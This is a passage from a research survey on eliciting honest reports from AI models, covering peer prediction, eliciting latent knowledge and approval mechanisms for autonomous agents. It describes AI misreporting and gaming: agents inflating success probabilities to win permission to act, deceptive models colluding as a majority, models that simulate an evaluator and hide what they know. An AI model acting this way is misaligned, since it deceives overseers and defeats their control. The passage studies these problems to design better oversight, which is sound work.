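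Before training, the user's opinion changed the model's answer on 23 percent of the test questions. After training, that fell to 4 percent, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 percent. The test had only 100 questions and the researchers trained each version once, but the effect is large.

It is less clear that the theory explains the reduction in sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues also tried two versions of a "robust" truth serum, designed to keep honesty an equilibrium in small groups, and neither reduced sycophancy. Peer Truth Serum did, although it doesn't ask for predictions. The successful rules gave higher rewards for rarer answers. The researchers conjecture that this premium, not the honest equilibrium, reduced sycophancy.

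Unanimity was also a problem in practice. Once all 64 responses agree and predict that they will, they all score zero and training gets no signal. Two of the training runs ended in this state. As responses converge, the common answer can earn a positive score because predictions of its frequency lag behind its actual frequency.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) extends peer prediction to free text. A third model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is before and after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant earns the change in log probability. An answer that raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.5 earns ln 2.5, or 0.92, while a misleading answer that lowers it from 0.2 to 0.1 earns −0.69.

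Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same starting probabilities, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium has a higher payoff. A second theorem allows the starting probabilities to differ, as long as there are many participants and experts drawn from the same population.

For their training test, they first taught Llama-3.1-8B to deceive, using 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, one with a high peer score and one with a low one. The answers came from four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about one sixtieth of Llama's size. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than asking SmolLM-135M, or even the much larger Mistral-7B, to judge the answers directly.

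Qiu and colleagues also report that peer prediction detects deception better when the expert is much weaker than the participants. Direct judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. Their explanation is that a weak expert can't solve the problem itself, so it relies more on the answer it reads and a misleading answer does more damage.

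The same property makes a strong expert a poor choice. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were correct, for three sizes of expert or judge.

| Method | 135 million parameters | 0.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.19 | −0.16 |
| Direct judge | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to get higher peer scores than right ones. When Qiu and colleagues averaged scores within each subject, the correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

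Chen and colleagues used peer prediction without changing any model's weights. Three models of about seven billion parameters each judged whether an answer was correct, repeated rounds of Kong's rule adjusted each model's probability of calling it correct, and a majority vote then decided. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the vote was right 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 60.0 percent for the best rival method and 62.7 percent for the best of the three models alone. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the vote was right 22.5 percent of the time and the best rival 18.1 percent. Both scores are below the 25 percent expected from random guessing among four options, so agreement among the models was little use on questions that none of them could answer well.

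### When the respondents make the same mistakes

Chen and colleagues assume that the models' judgements are independent once the truth is fixed, arguing that each model processes the question separately. But language models learn from much of the same text, so they can make the same mistakes even when they process the question separately.

The juries of similar models in the last section shared errors, and findings differ on whether using models from different developers reduces this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer substantially more often if they shared a developer or a base architecture. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The first study mainly covered multiple-choice answers and the second covered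 preferences between responses, which may explain the difference. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine model judges was worth about two independent ones. Under the usual formula for averaging equally correlated errors, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

A group of models can be useful even when its members share mistakes. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes an earlier test by Schoenegger and colleagues, in which the median forecast of 12 models on 31 questions was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. But with so few questions, the test could have detected only a large difference. And unlike a median, a peer score rewards the models for resembling each other.

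To see the effect, suppose three models judge claims, half of which are true. Two of them come from the same family, are right 80 percent of the time and always give the same answer. The third is right 90 percent of the time and makes its mistakes independently. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays as follows:

| Pair | Agreement on the same claim | Agreement on different claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
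| The two related models | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| A related model and the third | 74% | 50% | 0.24 |

Averaged over its two peers, each related model scores 0.37, while the third model, which is the most accurate, scores 0.24. If the third model can predict the others' mistakes, it can raise its score to 0.50 by copying them, just as the economist could raise hers by moving her report towards the computer scientists' view.

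The Bayesian truth serum can also reward a popular error over the correct answer. Suppose that 80 percent of a model's responses repeat a myth and that the typical prediction of that share was 70 percent. The myth then earns an information score of +0.13, and the correct answer earns −0.41. Mytsyk and colleagues state that their method elicits the model's own belief. It can teach a model to keep the answer it would have given without the user's opinion, which helps when that answer is right. They also cite a warning by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues that polling models can amplify misconceptions the models share.

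Deliberate deception raises the same difficulty when there are many deceivers. Qiu and colleagues' theorems cover a single participant that deceives while the others stay honest. In one experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama and the expert was Mistral-7B. A single deceiver scored lower than the honest copies, but when two or three of the four were deceptive, the deceivers scored higher. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M as the expert, a participant still did better on average by being honest, however many of the others were deceptive. A weak expert therefore gives some protection against a deceptive majority, but the researchers have no theorem that guarantees this, and they call collusion a challenging open problem.

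A guarantee about lone deceivers is also poorly suited to training, because when all the respondents are samples from one model, an update changes them all together. Mytsyk and colleagues address this by proving that a group can't raise its average information score by adopting a common rule for altering its answers, at least in the limit of a large group. The theorem starts from whatever the model already believes, so it doesn't cover mistakes that earlier training introduced into those beliefs.

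The claim that peer prediction resists deception is therefore best supported where only a minority of models deceive and the honest models mostly don't share mistakes. Developers can check the second condition by comparing peer scores with an answer key on a small set of questions. Qiu and colleagues recommend the same test for choosing a suitable expert. The test requires questions with known answers, though, and models may share different mistakes on questions that nobody can check.

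## Does a model trained on checkable questions stay honest on uncheckable ones?

Developers who have no answer key for the questions they care about can train a model on questions that do have one and then ask it the others. This plan assumes that honest reporting scores highest during training and that the model will also report honestly where nobody can check. A proper scoring rule supports only the first assumption. After training, the model is no longer scored and keeps applying whatever reporting policy it learned. Two policies that produce the same reports on every training question get the same scores under any scoring rule, even if only one of them is honest on uncheckable questions.

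### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that looks for actions whose predicted results look good. Some actions would make the picture look good by tampering with the cameras. The model may have inferred that the picture is false, and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is how to train it to report this.

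The standard example, which also appears in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, is a diamond in a room watched by a camera. Suppose a model reports the probability that the diamond is still there. During training, an evaluator opens the room after each report and records what they find. The model could learn to be a "direct translator", which reports the probability that the diamond is there, or a "human simulator", which reports the probability that the evaluator will conclude it is there.

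| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing has happened | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Training: a thief took the diamond | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| In use: a thief took it and faked the picture, and nobody opens the room | 0.02 | 0.97 |

In training, the evaluator's conclusion always matches the facts, so the direct translator and the human simulator earn the same score on every question under the Brier score, the log score or any other. In the last row, the human simulator's misreporting would lose it an expected 0.90 under the Brier score if its report were scored against the facts, but nobody opens the room to check them. If the developer instead scored the answers against what the evaluator concludes from the picture, the direct translator would expect to lose 0.90.

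Staging some thefts with faked pictures during training doesn't solve the problem. It would catch a model that only describes the picture. But if the evaluator opens the room afterwards, they record the theft, and a human simulator predicts that record correctly.

### The impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this difficulty into a theorem. They describe a model's situation as a graph that shows which facts cause which others, what the model can observe and what determines its reward. Their main terms are:

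- **Latent variable:** a fact that someone can't observe directly when making a decision. In their weather example, the developers see measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind but not whether the sun was shining. They can't reward an answer about sunshine by comparing it with the sunshine itself.
- **Training strategy:** a reward that depends only on what the developers observe, a way of collecting training data, and an algorithm that turns an initial model into a trained one.
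- **Robustly capable:** said of a model that earns the highest possible expected reward in every situation under consideration.
- **Honest:** said of a model that always gives the answer it considers most probable. A truthful model gives the correct answer. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman is honest but not truthful.

The theorem assumes that the reward follows the evaluator's best guess, which is right in every training situation but wrong in at least one other. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable models, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. The proof has four steps:

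1. Compare two goals, giving the most probable answer and matching the evaluator's verdict.
2. In training, the verdict is always right, so the same answers are best for both goals.
3. A model that understands the world correctly and always pursues the second goal therefore earns the highest possible training reward. It is one of the models that the strategy may produce.
4. Where the evaluator errs, this model gives the evaluator's wrong answer, even though it considers another answer more probable.

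Perfect feedback does not avoid the problem, because step 2 relies on the feedback being perfect. The developers could add situations in which the evaluator errs, but then some of the feedback would be wrong. A second theorem shows that in this case, if the model can predict the evaluator's mistakes, every robustly capable model simulates the evaluator.

Both theorems concern single answers, but the first argument also works for probabilities. If the verdict always matches the truth in training, the two have the same probability, and a proper score rewards reporting either one. The second problem affects more cases when the model reports probabilities. If the evaluator accepts 20 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of right ones, as in the earlier example, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth only when an answer's chance of being right is between about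 0.43 and 0.5. But the probability with the best expected score almost always differs from the answer's chance of being right.

### Certain, likely and unknown

Friedl and colleagues summarise their result as showing that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest model. The theorem is narrower because it assumes indifference, meaning that, for all the developers know, training may produce any model with the highest reward. Given that assumption, the proof only has to show that one of those models is dishonest.

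Real training algorithms reach some solutions much more easily than others. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a popular essay, says that when the training answers contain no errors, a model chooses between the truth and the questioner's opinion for inscrutable reasons or by flipping a coin. A coin flip would make half of all models dishonest, while an inscrutable tendency could make nearly all of them honest, or nearly none. The theorem allows for a strategy that produces an honest model 99 times in 100, but it shows that the developers can't establish this from the training rewards alone.

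Nobody knows which rule training favours. Unlike a direct translator, a human simulator needs a description of how people reason. But a direct translator has to turn the model's internal picture of the world into human terms, and the Alignment Research Center, in *ARC's first technical report*, calls this the core difficulty. Friedl and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the model and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so their theorem shows that a problem remains even if the model uses our concepts.

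### Paying for honesty and training for it

Friedl and colleagues name two differences between ELK and the problem that proper scoring rules solve. First, a scoring rule takes the respondent's preferences as fixed, whereas ELK requires training that shapes what the model pursues. Second, a scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy in a particular situation by rewarding it, but ELK is meant to let a user later ask a question and get an honest answer without offering a reward. They compare scoring rules to a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them, but only because the auctioneer actually hands it over.

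The other difference is that a scoring rule evaluates a probability, whereas ELK, as they define it, concerns plain statements such as "The sun is shining". They focus on these because language models mostly make statements in conversation. This difference matters less, since developers can train a model to state probabilities, as in RLCR.

They also cite a 2014 proof by Heinrich that no scoring rule elicits the most probable value. The proof can't apply to questions with a fixed list of possible answers, because a reward of 1 or 0, such as RLVR's, is then highest on average for the most probable answer. Their example of a referee whose calls are later checked by video relies on this.

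### Changing the data or looking inside

Some methods are designed to make simulating the evaluator harder. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a model to take on a second, honest persona that reveals what the model knows. If someone who saw only the model's output could have written the training examples, the persona's easiest strategy would be to imitate that person. An external model therefore writes the examples. It is given both a biased and an unbiased set of instructions, and told which set produced each response. This penalises imitating a reviewer who sees only the output, but the persona could still imitate one who also knows the instructions.

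In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), developers vary the quality of oversight during training and tell the model how good it is. When they use the model, they ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve, hoping it will extrapolate from the increasingly good evaluators it saw in training. But models that agree about every evaluator in training may still disagree about the ideal one, so the theorem applies here too if training doesn't favour any of these models over the others.

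The theorem leaves more room for methods that examine a model's internal activations as well as its answers. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for such ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but found possible counterexamples to the main families of proposals. Three of the ideas were:

- **Reward answers that vary with the model's internal state.** When two different situations produce the same picture, a direct translator can tell them apart and a human simulator can't. But a human simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers and pick any story that fits the picture.
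- **Penalise reliance on many activations.** A direct translator may need different parts of the network from a human simulator. But sometimes fewer activations are enough to work out what a person will believe than to work out what is true.
- **Penalise abrupt changes in the answers.** Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera a little faster each time, until it goes up between two frames. The human simulator's answer suddenly changes, though the theft hardly does. But the model might store its knowledge as something like sentences, where adding the word "not" changes everything. A direct translator's answers would then be abrupt too.

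These counterexamples show what could go wrong, but not what usually happens. The Center wants a method that works in the worst case, so an idea it rejects might still make honesty more likely.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The most ambitious case for optimism is "Scientist AI", which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced as a capable system without goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more formal version. They set out requirements for a system that nobody has yet built:

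1. **Separate facts from claims.** The training data record most texts as statements by a particular source. One example is a claim in the Flat Earth Society's FAQ that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The data record only that the society made the claim. Direct measurements, computer outputs and proofs count as facts.
2. **Ask whether each claim is true.** The truth of the claim becomes an unobserved variable. The model gives it a probability and uses it to explain why people said what they said.
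3. **Aim for the Bayesian posterior.** For each statement, the target is the probability that follows from a broad set of starting assumptions and a fixed dataset.
4. **Ignore the effects of predictions.** Training never rewards or selects a model because of what its predictions bring about. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance.
5. **Check before answering.** In use, the system estimates whether releasing an answer would cause serious harm, and withholds the answer if the risk is too high.

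Here, a predictor is called honest if it reports approximately the posterior and has no stake in the effects of its answers. An honest predictor can still be wrong, for example because its data are poor.

Bengio and colleagues prove, in their main theorem, that training produces a dangerous predictor with probability at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They don't measure R or C. They argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated underestimates of risk, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards harm.

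Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. The ambiguity remains even when a system has no goals. A predictor could treat "the diamond is there" as meaning "a careful person would conclude that the diamond is there". Without aiming to deceive anyone, it would then report a probability of 0.97 even when a thief has faked the picture.

Bengio and colleagues answer that the truth of a claim can explain measurements, translations and statements from many sources at once, so training a model to account for all of them compactly should favour the ordinary meaning over the other reading. If so, the impossibility theorem doesn't apply. But they list this effect of training as an assumption that needs testing. Their formal convergence result covers only statements that someone could in principle observe or deduce from observations. For other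 statements, such as those about what another person is thinking, they offer an informal argument.

The argument that dangerous predictors are rare is also weaker for a human simulator. Many independent errors are unlikely to line up by chance, but a human simulator follows a single rule, "report what people would believe", which would produce coordinated errors wherever people are easy to fool. Training data that is mostly human claims might favour that rule, which would make C large.

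Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved ELK, but argue that their safety guarantee doesn't require a full solution. The guarantee concerns large, coordinated harms, so it offers little to a user who wants an honest answer to one uncheckable question. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a system that also includes independent verification and operational controls.

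### What transfer experiments can show

Experiments give some direct evidence that calibration learned on one subject carries over to others. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state their confidence before and after reasoning about mathematics problems, and their calibration improved on difficult science questions (GPQA) and trivia (TriviaQA). The paper treats a third test, SimpleQA, separately as a more extreme change of subject, and notes that calibration on unfamiliar questions remains difficult. RLCR also improved calibration on unfamiliar datasets, though the remaining error was large.

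These results make it less likely that models learn to be calibrated only on the subjects they trained on. But the test questions all have known answers, because nobody could measure calibration without them. Where the answer key is right, an honest model and one that predicts the evaluator's verdict should give the same reports, so the test results can't show which kind a model is.

A more informative test would use questions that the researchers can answer but the evaluator can't. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts, all of them correct. Researchers could then show the model code with planted errors too subtle for the engineer to find. An honest model would report any error it noticed, while an evaluation simulator would call the code correct.

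### Can a model believe something it does not report?

A model can be dishonest only if it has something like a belief that differs from its report. In the theory of scoring rules, the probability of an event given the model's input can stand in for a belief, but a report that differs from this probability might just be inaccurate. To call the report dishonest, we need evidence that the model has the better answer in a form it could use.

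Friedl and colleagues treat a model's beliefs as an internal causal picture of the world. They rely on Richens and Everitt's theorem that a model must have learned an approximately correct picture if it makes nearly optimal decisions in a wide enough range of conditions. The theorem covers tasks in which the model's decision affects only its reward, and current models are often far from optimal.

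Philosophers disagree about what counts as a belief. Representational accounts define it as an internal state with a certain content, while dispositional accounts define it as a pattern of behaviour. If a model said that the diamond was safe but sent guards after the thief, a dispositionalist would have reason to say that the model believed the diamond was gone.

Evidence from models' activations gives the representational approach some support. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors only when the word "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then used linear probes to read answers from the models' activations. The probes usually recovered the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one, especially when they read the middle layers. The models therefore still contained the right information, though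 they had been deliberately trained to err. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* also cites work by Burns and colleagues that found directions related to truth in models' activations without using labelled answers.

A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model believes it. *Two challenges for ELK* discusses how hard it is to distinguish beliefs from other representations. A language model may also represent what a speaker thinks, what a character in a story would say or what an evaluator will conclude. If researchers train a probe only on questions they can check, it might find the evaluator's conclusion instead of the truth, because the two match on all those questions. Mallen and colleagues knew the right answers to their questions, so their experiment can distinguish the truth from the model's planted errors, but not from what a well-informed evaluator would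 say.

Developers may not need to settle every question about belief. In the abstract of a talk on ELK, Christiano argues that eliciting knowledge only in straightforward cases would get developers much of the way to deploying powerful AI safely. In these cases, there is little doubt about what a model knows or how to describe it. His example is a video model that works out the positions and speeds of objects to predict the next frame. A missing diamond might also be a straightforward case, if the model had tracked the diamond as it left the room.

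## What happens when the report also decides whether the AI may act?

Suppose an AI agent asks to install an update on a company's servers without waiting for an engineer. It reports the probability that the update will work, and the company allows the installation if that probability is high enough. The agent later receives a Brier score for its report. If it also gains something from getting permission, honesty may no longer be its best strategy.

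### Compensating an expert with a stake in the decision

Boutilier studied this problem for experts in general in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011). In his example, a mayor asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain, then decides whether to hold a ceremony in the park or a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the ceremony takes place there.

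Suppose the mayor chooses the hall if the reported chance of rain is at least 0.4, and the kickback is worth 0.09 on the scale of the Brier score. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.3 can report 0.4, which lowers the expected score by 0.01 but earns the 0.09 kickback.

The mayor can remove the temptation by deducting 0.09 from the forecaster's pay whenever the ceremony is in the hall. Boutilier proves that a payment rule makes honesty optimal exactly when it has this form:

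payment = proper score − the expert's benefit from the decision

The benefit and the deduction cancel, which leaves the expert with an ordinary proper score. The expert doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold in advance, as long as the mayor promises to deduct the expert's benefit from whichever decision follows.

A deduction may discourage the forecaster from reporting at all, though. A forecaster who expects the mayor to choose the hall anyway could say nothing and keep the whole kickback. To ensure that the forecaster takes part, the mayor has to pay enough to make an honest report at least as attractive as getting the preferred decision without one. An employer who can require a forecast avoids this expense.

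The mayor must also know the size of the kickback. If the mayor deducts only 0.05, a benefit of 0.04 remains, and forecasters with beliefs between 0.2 and 0.4 still gain by reporting 0.4. If the mayor deducts 0.13, forecasters with beliefs between 0.4 and 0.6 gain by reporting just under 0.4. Under the Brier score, the largest misreport is the square root of the mayor's error about the kickback. Boutilier derives similar limits for other scores and for more than two possible decisions.

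He also points out that only misreports that change the decision matter, so the score needs to be strict only near the threshold. One way to do this is to add a bet that in effect gives the forecaster a share in the mayor's gains and losses. Anyone who reports 0.4 or more receives an extra 0.6 if it rains and loses 0.4 if it doesn't. The bet is worth p − 0.4 on average to a forecaster with belief p, so it rewards those who honestly report more than 0.4 and penalises those who exaggerate to reach it. With 0.04 of the kickback left over, only forecasters with beliefs above about 0.36 would exaggerate, compared with everyone above 0.2 without the bet.

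### Choosing the bar when the payments are fixed

Lovén and Tarkoma apply the same idea to AI agents but assume that the overseer controls only the approval rule. A training pipeline has already fixed the score, and no one can deduct the agent's benefit from autonomy, because it isn't money.

Suppose an approved action brings the overseer 6 if it succeeds and −4 if it fails, while refusing permission brings 0. The overseer breaks even at a success probability of 0.4 and would like to approve exactly the actions with at least that chance. The agent knows the true chance p and chooses the report r that maximises

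prize × (probability of approval at r) − (r − p)²

The prize is the value of approval to the agent divided by the weight the agent puts on the Brier score. In Lovén and Tarkoma's example, the prize is 0.09, so the agent would misstate its probability by up to 0.3 to get approval.

The obvious rule is to approve any report of 0.4 or more. An agent with a true chance of 0.1 can just afford to report 0.4, so this bar lets in every agent with a chance of 0.1 or higher. A bar at 0.7 gives the right decisions:

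| True chance | Report and decision, bar at 0.4 | Report and decision, bar at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05, refused | 0.05, refused |
| 0.20 | 0.40, approved | 0.20, refused |
| 0.35 | 0.40, approved | 0.35, refused |
| 0.50 | 0.50, approved | 0.70, approved |
| 0.65 | 0.65, approved | 0.70, approved |
| 0.80 | 0.80, approved | 0.80, approved |

With the bar at 0.7, an agent whose honest report would be 0.4 does equally well by reporting honestly or exaggerating. Agents below 0.4 would lose more in score by exaggerating than they would gain from approval, so they report honestly and the overseer refuses them. Agents between 0.4 and 0.7 all report 0.7. The overseer's decisions are right, since it wants to approve the agents who exaggerate, but many of the reports are wrong.

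If the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the overseer gains an average of 1.8 per request from perfect decisions. With the bar at 0.4, the overseer loses a quarter of this by approving bad actions.

Lovén and Tarkoma call 0.7 the reserve report. In general, this is the report at which an agent at the break-even chance would lose exactly as much expected score by misreporting as the prize is worth. They prove that a bar set at the reserve sorts agents perfectly under every strictly proper score, unless the prize is too large. The right bar varies with the score, and would be about 0.61 with the log score and a prize of 0.09 on that score's scale. The overseer can set it without knowing how common good and bad actions will be.

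### Why honest reports and perfect sorting conflict

If every agent reported honestly, perfect sorting would mean refusing a report of 0.39 and approving one of 0.41. An agent whose honest report is 0.39 could then gain 0.09 by reporting 0.41, and would lose 0.0004 in expected score for misreporting.

Making approval more gradual doesn't restore honesty either. For honesty to be optimal everywhere, the approval probabilities at two reports can't differ by more than the squared distance between the reports, divided by 0.09. If the scale from 0 to 1 is divided into 1,000 equal steps, approval can change by at most 0.000011 per step, or 0.011 over the whole scale. With more steps, the limit for the whole scale shrinks towards zero. The approval probability must therefore be the same for every report, which means the overseer ignores the reports. Lovén and Tarkoma prove this for smooth, strictly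 proper scores in general.

This also limits Boutilier's suggestion that partly random decisions could make honesty optimal if the score penalised misreports strongly enough. Randomness can make the misreports smaller, but under a smooth score it can't eliminate them while the expert still has any stake in the decision.

Honest reports and good decisions are compatible if someone can deduct from the agent's score when it gets approval. A deduction of exactly 0.09 makes the agent indifferent to permission, so the bar can go back to 0.4. This is the same deduction as Boutilier's, and Lovén and Tarkoma show that every honest mechanism in their setting amounts to a proper score minus such a deduction. It makes the reports honest but doesn't improve the decisions, which were already right with the bar at 0.7.

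Whether the charge is worth having depends on who else uses the reports. If the company discards the number after deciding, inflating it does no harm. Lovén and Tarkoma contrast this with a triage score that a clinician reads, forecasts that someone averages, and risk estimates that determine an insurance premium. In these cases, a report of 0.7 could stand for any chance between 0.4 and 0.7, and no later correction can recover the original number.

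### What the overseer has to know

The right bar depends on the prize, which is a property of the agent's training. With the bar at 0.7, agents get approval if their true chance is at least 0.7 minus the square root of the prize. If the overseer wants to approve agents with a chance of at least 0.4, this bar is right only when the prize is 0.09. If the prize is 0.16, the overseer also approves agents with chances between 0.3 and 0.4. If it is 0.04, the overseer turns away good agents with chances between 0.4 and 0.5. Lovén and Tarkoma acknowledge that the bar is only as accurate as the overseer's estimate of the prize.

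Developers who control the training can make the prize smaller by giving accuracy more weight. Nine times the weight would cut the prize from 0.09 to 0.01, which would lower the bar to 0.5 and limit misreports to 0.1.

But more weight on accuracy can backfire if the agent also chooses what to propose. Like a model that deliberately answers wrongly, it can propose an action that is certain to fail and report a probability of 0. With a prize of 0.09, the agent does better this way unless its best honest proposal has more than a 0.9 chance of success, or about 0.99 with a prize of 0.01. A large enough reward for success solves the problem here too, and the bar for permission does not change as long as the agent earns that reward with or without permission. Lovén and Tarkoma avoid the problem by taking the agent's chance of success as given. They also assume that the agent receives its score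 after a refusal, although nobody may learn whether the refused action would have worked.

The overseer must also commit to the rule. Suppose an agent reports 0.5 when the bar is at 0.7. An overseer who believes the report will be tempted to approve, because 0.5 is above the break-even chance. If agents learn that 0.5 is enough, those with chances between 0.2 and 0.4 will start reporting 0.5, and the overseer will approve bad actions again.

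Finally, the agent has to maximise its reward. An honest agent with a chance of 0.5 reports 0.5, so the bar at 0.7 stops it from acting. If all agents were honest, this bar would lose a quarter of the value of perfect decisions, as much as the bar at 0.4 loses with agents that maximise their reward. An overseer who doesn't know which kind of agent is asking can't set one bar that is right for both.

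Trained models may fall somewhere in between, because training doesn't always find the best report. A sharp bar makes that report harder to find. If a model that reports 0.5 tries 0.6, it loses 0.01 and still doesn't get permission, so small changes won't lead it to 0.7.

Lovén and Tarkoma also describe a gradual rule, which they propose because no approval process can implement a sudden jump. The probability of approval is 0 up to a report of 0.4, then rises as (r − 0.4)²/0.09 until it reaches 1 at 0.7. For an agent with true chance p, raising the report within this range changes the expected reward at the rate

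2(r − 0.4) − 2(r − p) = 2(p − 0.4)

The reward therefore rises all the way to 0.7 if p is above 0.4, and falls if p is below it. The gradual rule sorts agents as well as the sharp bar does, and it may suit trained models better because small steps lead in the right direction. But the incentive is very weak near 0.4. Lovén and Tarkoma offer proofs and numerical examples but don't train a model under either rule.

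For decisions to be perfect, approval must rise steeply enough with the report. In the example, approval could rise in a straight line from 0 at a report of 0.55 to 1 at 0.7, a slope of 20/3. No gentler slope gives perfect decisions, because agents whose true chance is just above 0.4 would stop raising their reports before reaching full approval. A slope limit slightly below 20/3 does little harm. If the limit is 10 percent too low and the true chances are evenly spread, the best available rule loses less than 0.02 percent of the value of perfect decisions.

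### When approval is worth too much

No report can exceed 1, which limits how much expected score an agent can lose by exaggerating. Under the Brier score, an agent at 0.4 loses at most 0.6², or 0.36. If the prize is larger than this, even a rule that approves only reports of 1 will approve some bad agents. With a prize of 0.49, all agents with chances of 0.3 or more will report 1 under that rule.

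The overseer can reduce the expected prize by making approval uncertain. Lovén and Tarkoma propose approving reports of 1 with probability 0.36 divided by the prize, or about 73 percent in this case, and refusing all other reports. Agents whose belief is below 0.4 then expect to lose more in score by reporting 1 than they gain from the chance of approval. The overseer approves no bad actions but also refuses 27 percent of the good ones, and every approved agent has claimed to be certain.

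They prove that no other rule that refuses practically all bad agents does better. An overseer willing to accept some bad actions may prefer a different rule. With the payoffs above and evenly spread chances, always approving reports of 1 achieves 97 percent of the value of perfect decisions, compared with 73 percent for random approval. Random approval makes more sense if a bad approval could be disastrous. Lovén and Tarkoma leave open which rule is best for this case.

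Under the log score, the expected penalty for exaggerating confidence grows without limit as the report approaches certainty, so it can outweigh any prize for being allowed to act. Clipping the reported confidence puts a limit on that penalty. With a cap of 0.999, an agent whose true confidence is 0.4 loses at most about 3.5 in expected score (using natural logs) by exaggerating, so it would gain by exaggerating if the prize were larger than that.

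### Detecting inflated reports

An overseer can't detect exaggeration from a single outcome, because an action with a true 0.7 chance of success still fails three times in ten. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the number of outcomes needed to detect an inflation of size Δ is proportional to 1/Δ². Suppose an agent always reports 0.7. For the gap between its reports and its success rate to reach twice the standard error, the overseer needs about 11 outcomes if the true chance is 0.4, 96 if it is 0.6 and 8,600 if it is 0.69.

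The reports themselves may reveal the inflation sooner. With a bar at 0.7, many reports are exactly 0.7 and none fall between 0.4 and 0.7. Lovén and Tarkoma suggest looking for such a spike when many agents report at once, but you need to know roughly what honest reports would look like. The spike also doesn't show which of the agents reporting 0.7 are exaggerating.

Neither test shows why a report is too high, because an agent that honestly overestimates its chances produces the same success rate as one that deliberately exaggerates. Detection changes an agent's behaviour only if being caught makes it worse off. A credible threat to withdraw its autonomy would make approval less valuable, but Lovén and Tarkoma analyse only a single decision and leave repeated interactions to future work. An overseer who starts punishing inflation would also have to lower the approval threshold, because otherwise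 a good agent at 0.5 would be punished if it inflated its report and refused if it didn't.

### A proof of honesty without a decision

*Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (Lovén, 2026) proves that honest reporting is optimal in a different model of oversight. An agent has private information about an outcome, and a number M measures how informative that information is. The agent reports a value of M, which stands for a particular probability distribution over outcomes, and receives a pseudospherical score, which belongs to a known family of proper scores.

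The honesty result follows from the classical theory, as Lovén says. The true distribution is the best report under a strictly proper score, and it remains so when the agent can choose only from a smaller set that includes it. Different values of M must also stand for different distributions. The agent then has a strict reason to report the right value, whatever the overseer believes about M beforehand.

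Lovén adds a numerical margin for a geometric model in which the agent claims a region where it is competent, and may overstate or understate the precision of that claim. For such a misreport, the numerator of a ratio R measures how sharply the score varies, which Lovén treats as destabilising, and the denominator measures the stabilising effect of the score's curvature. When R is below 1, the stabilising effect is larger. If the outcome has two, three or four scored dimensions, and the score's power setting lies between that number and the next whole number, R is at most 0.7324, so the margin, 1 − R, is at least 0.2676.

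The 27 percent margin applies to one kind of misreport in the geometric model. It doesn't mean that a liar loses 27 percent of the score, or that honesty would survive an outside incentive of that size. With five dimensions, R stays below 1 for power settings up to 5.5718 and exceeds 1 from 5.5750. With six or seven, R peaked above 1 at all 42 settings that Lovén tried. Honest reporting is still optimal in all these cases, so it doesn't depend on the margin.

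Lovén proves the honesty result with a short argument, but the bound on R relies partly on computation. For M between 1.001 and 20, a program evaluated R at 510 points and found a maximum of about 0.703. To cover the gaps between points, Lovén estimated how fast R can change, which raised the bound to 0.7324. Lovén calls this result "semi-rigorous" because the estimates come from sampled values rather than interval arithmetic, which keeps guaranteed limits on every rounding error. The bound for very small M has an ordinary proof, while the one for large M combines proofs with more computation. The results for five or more dimensions are numerical.

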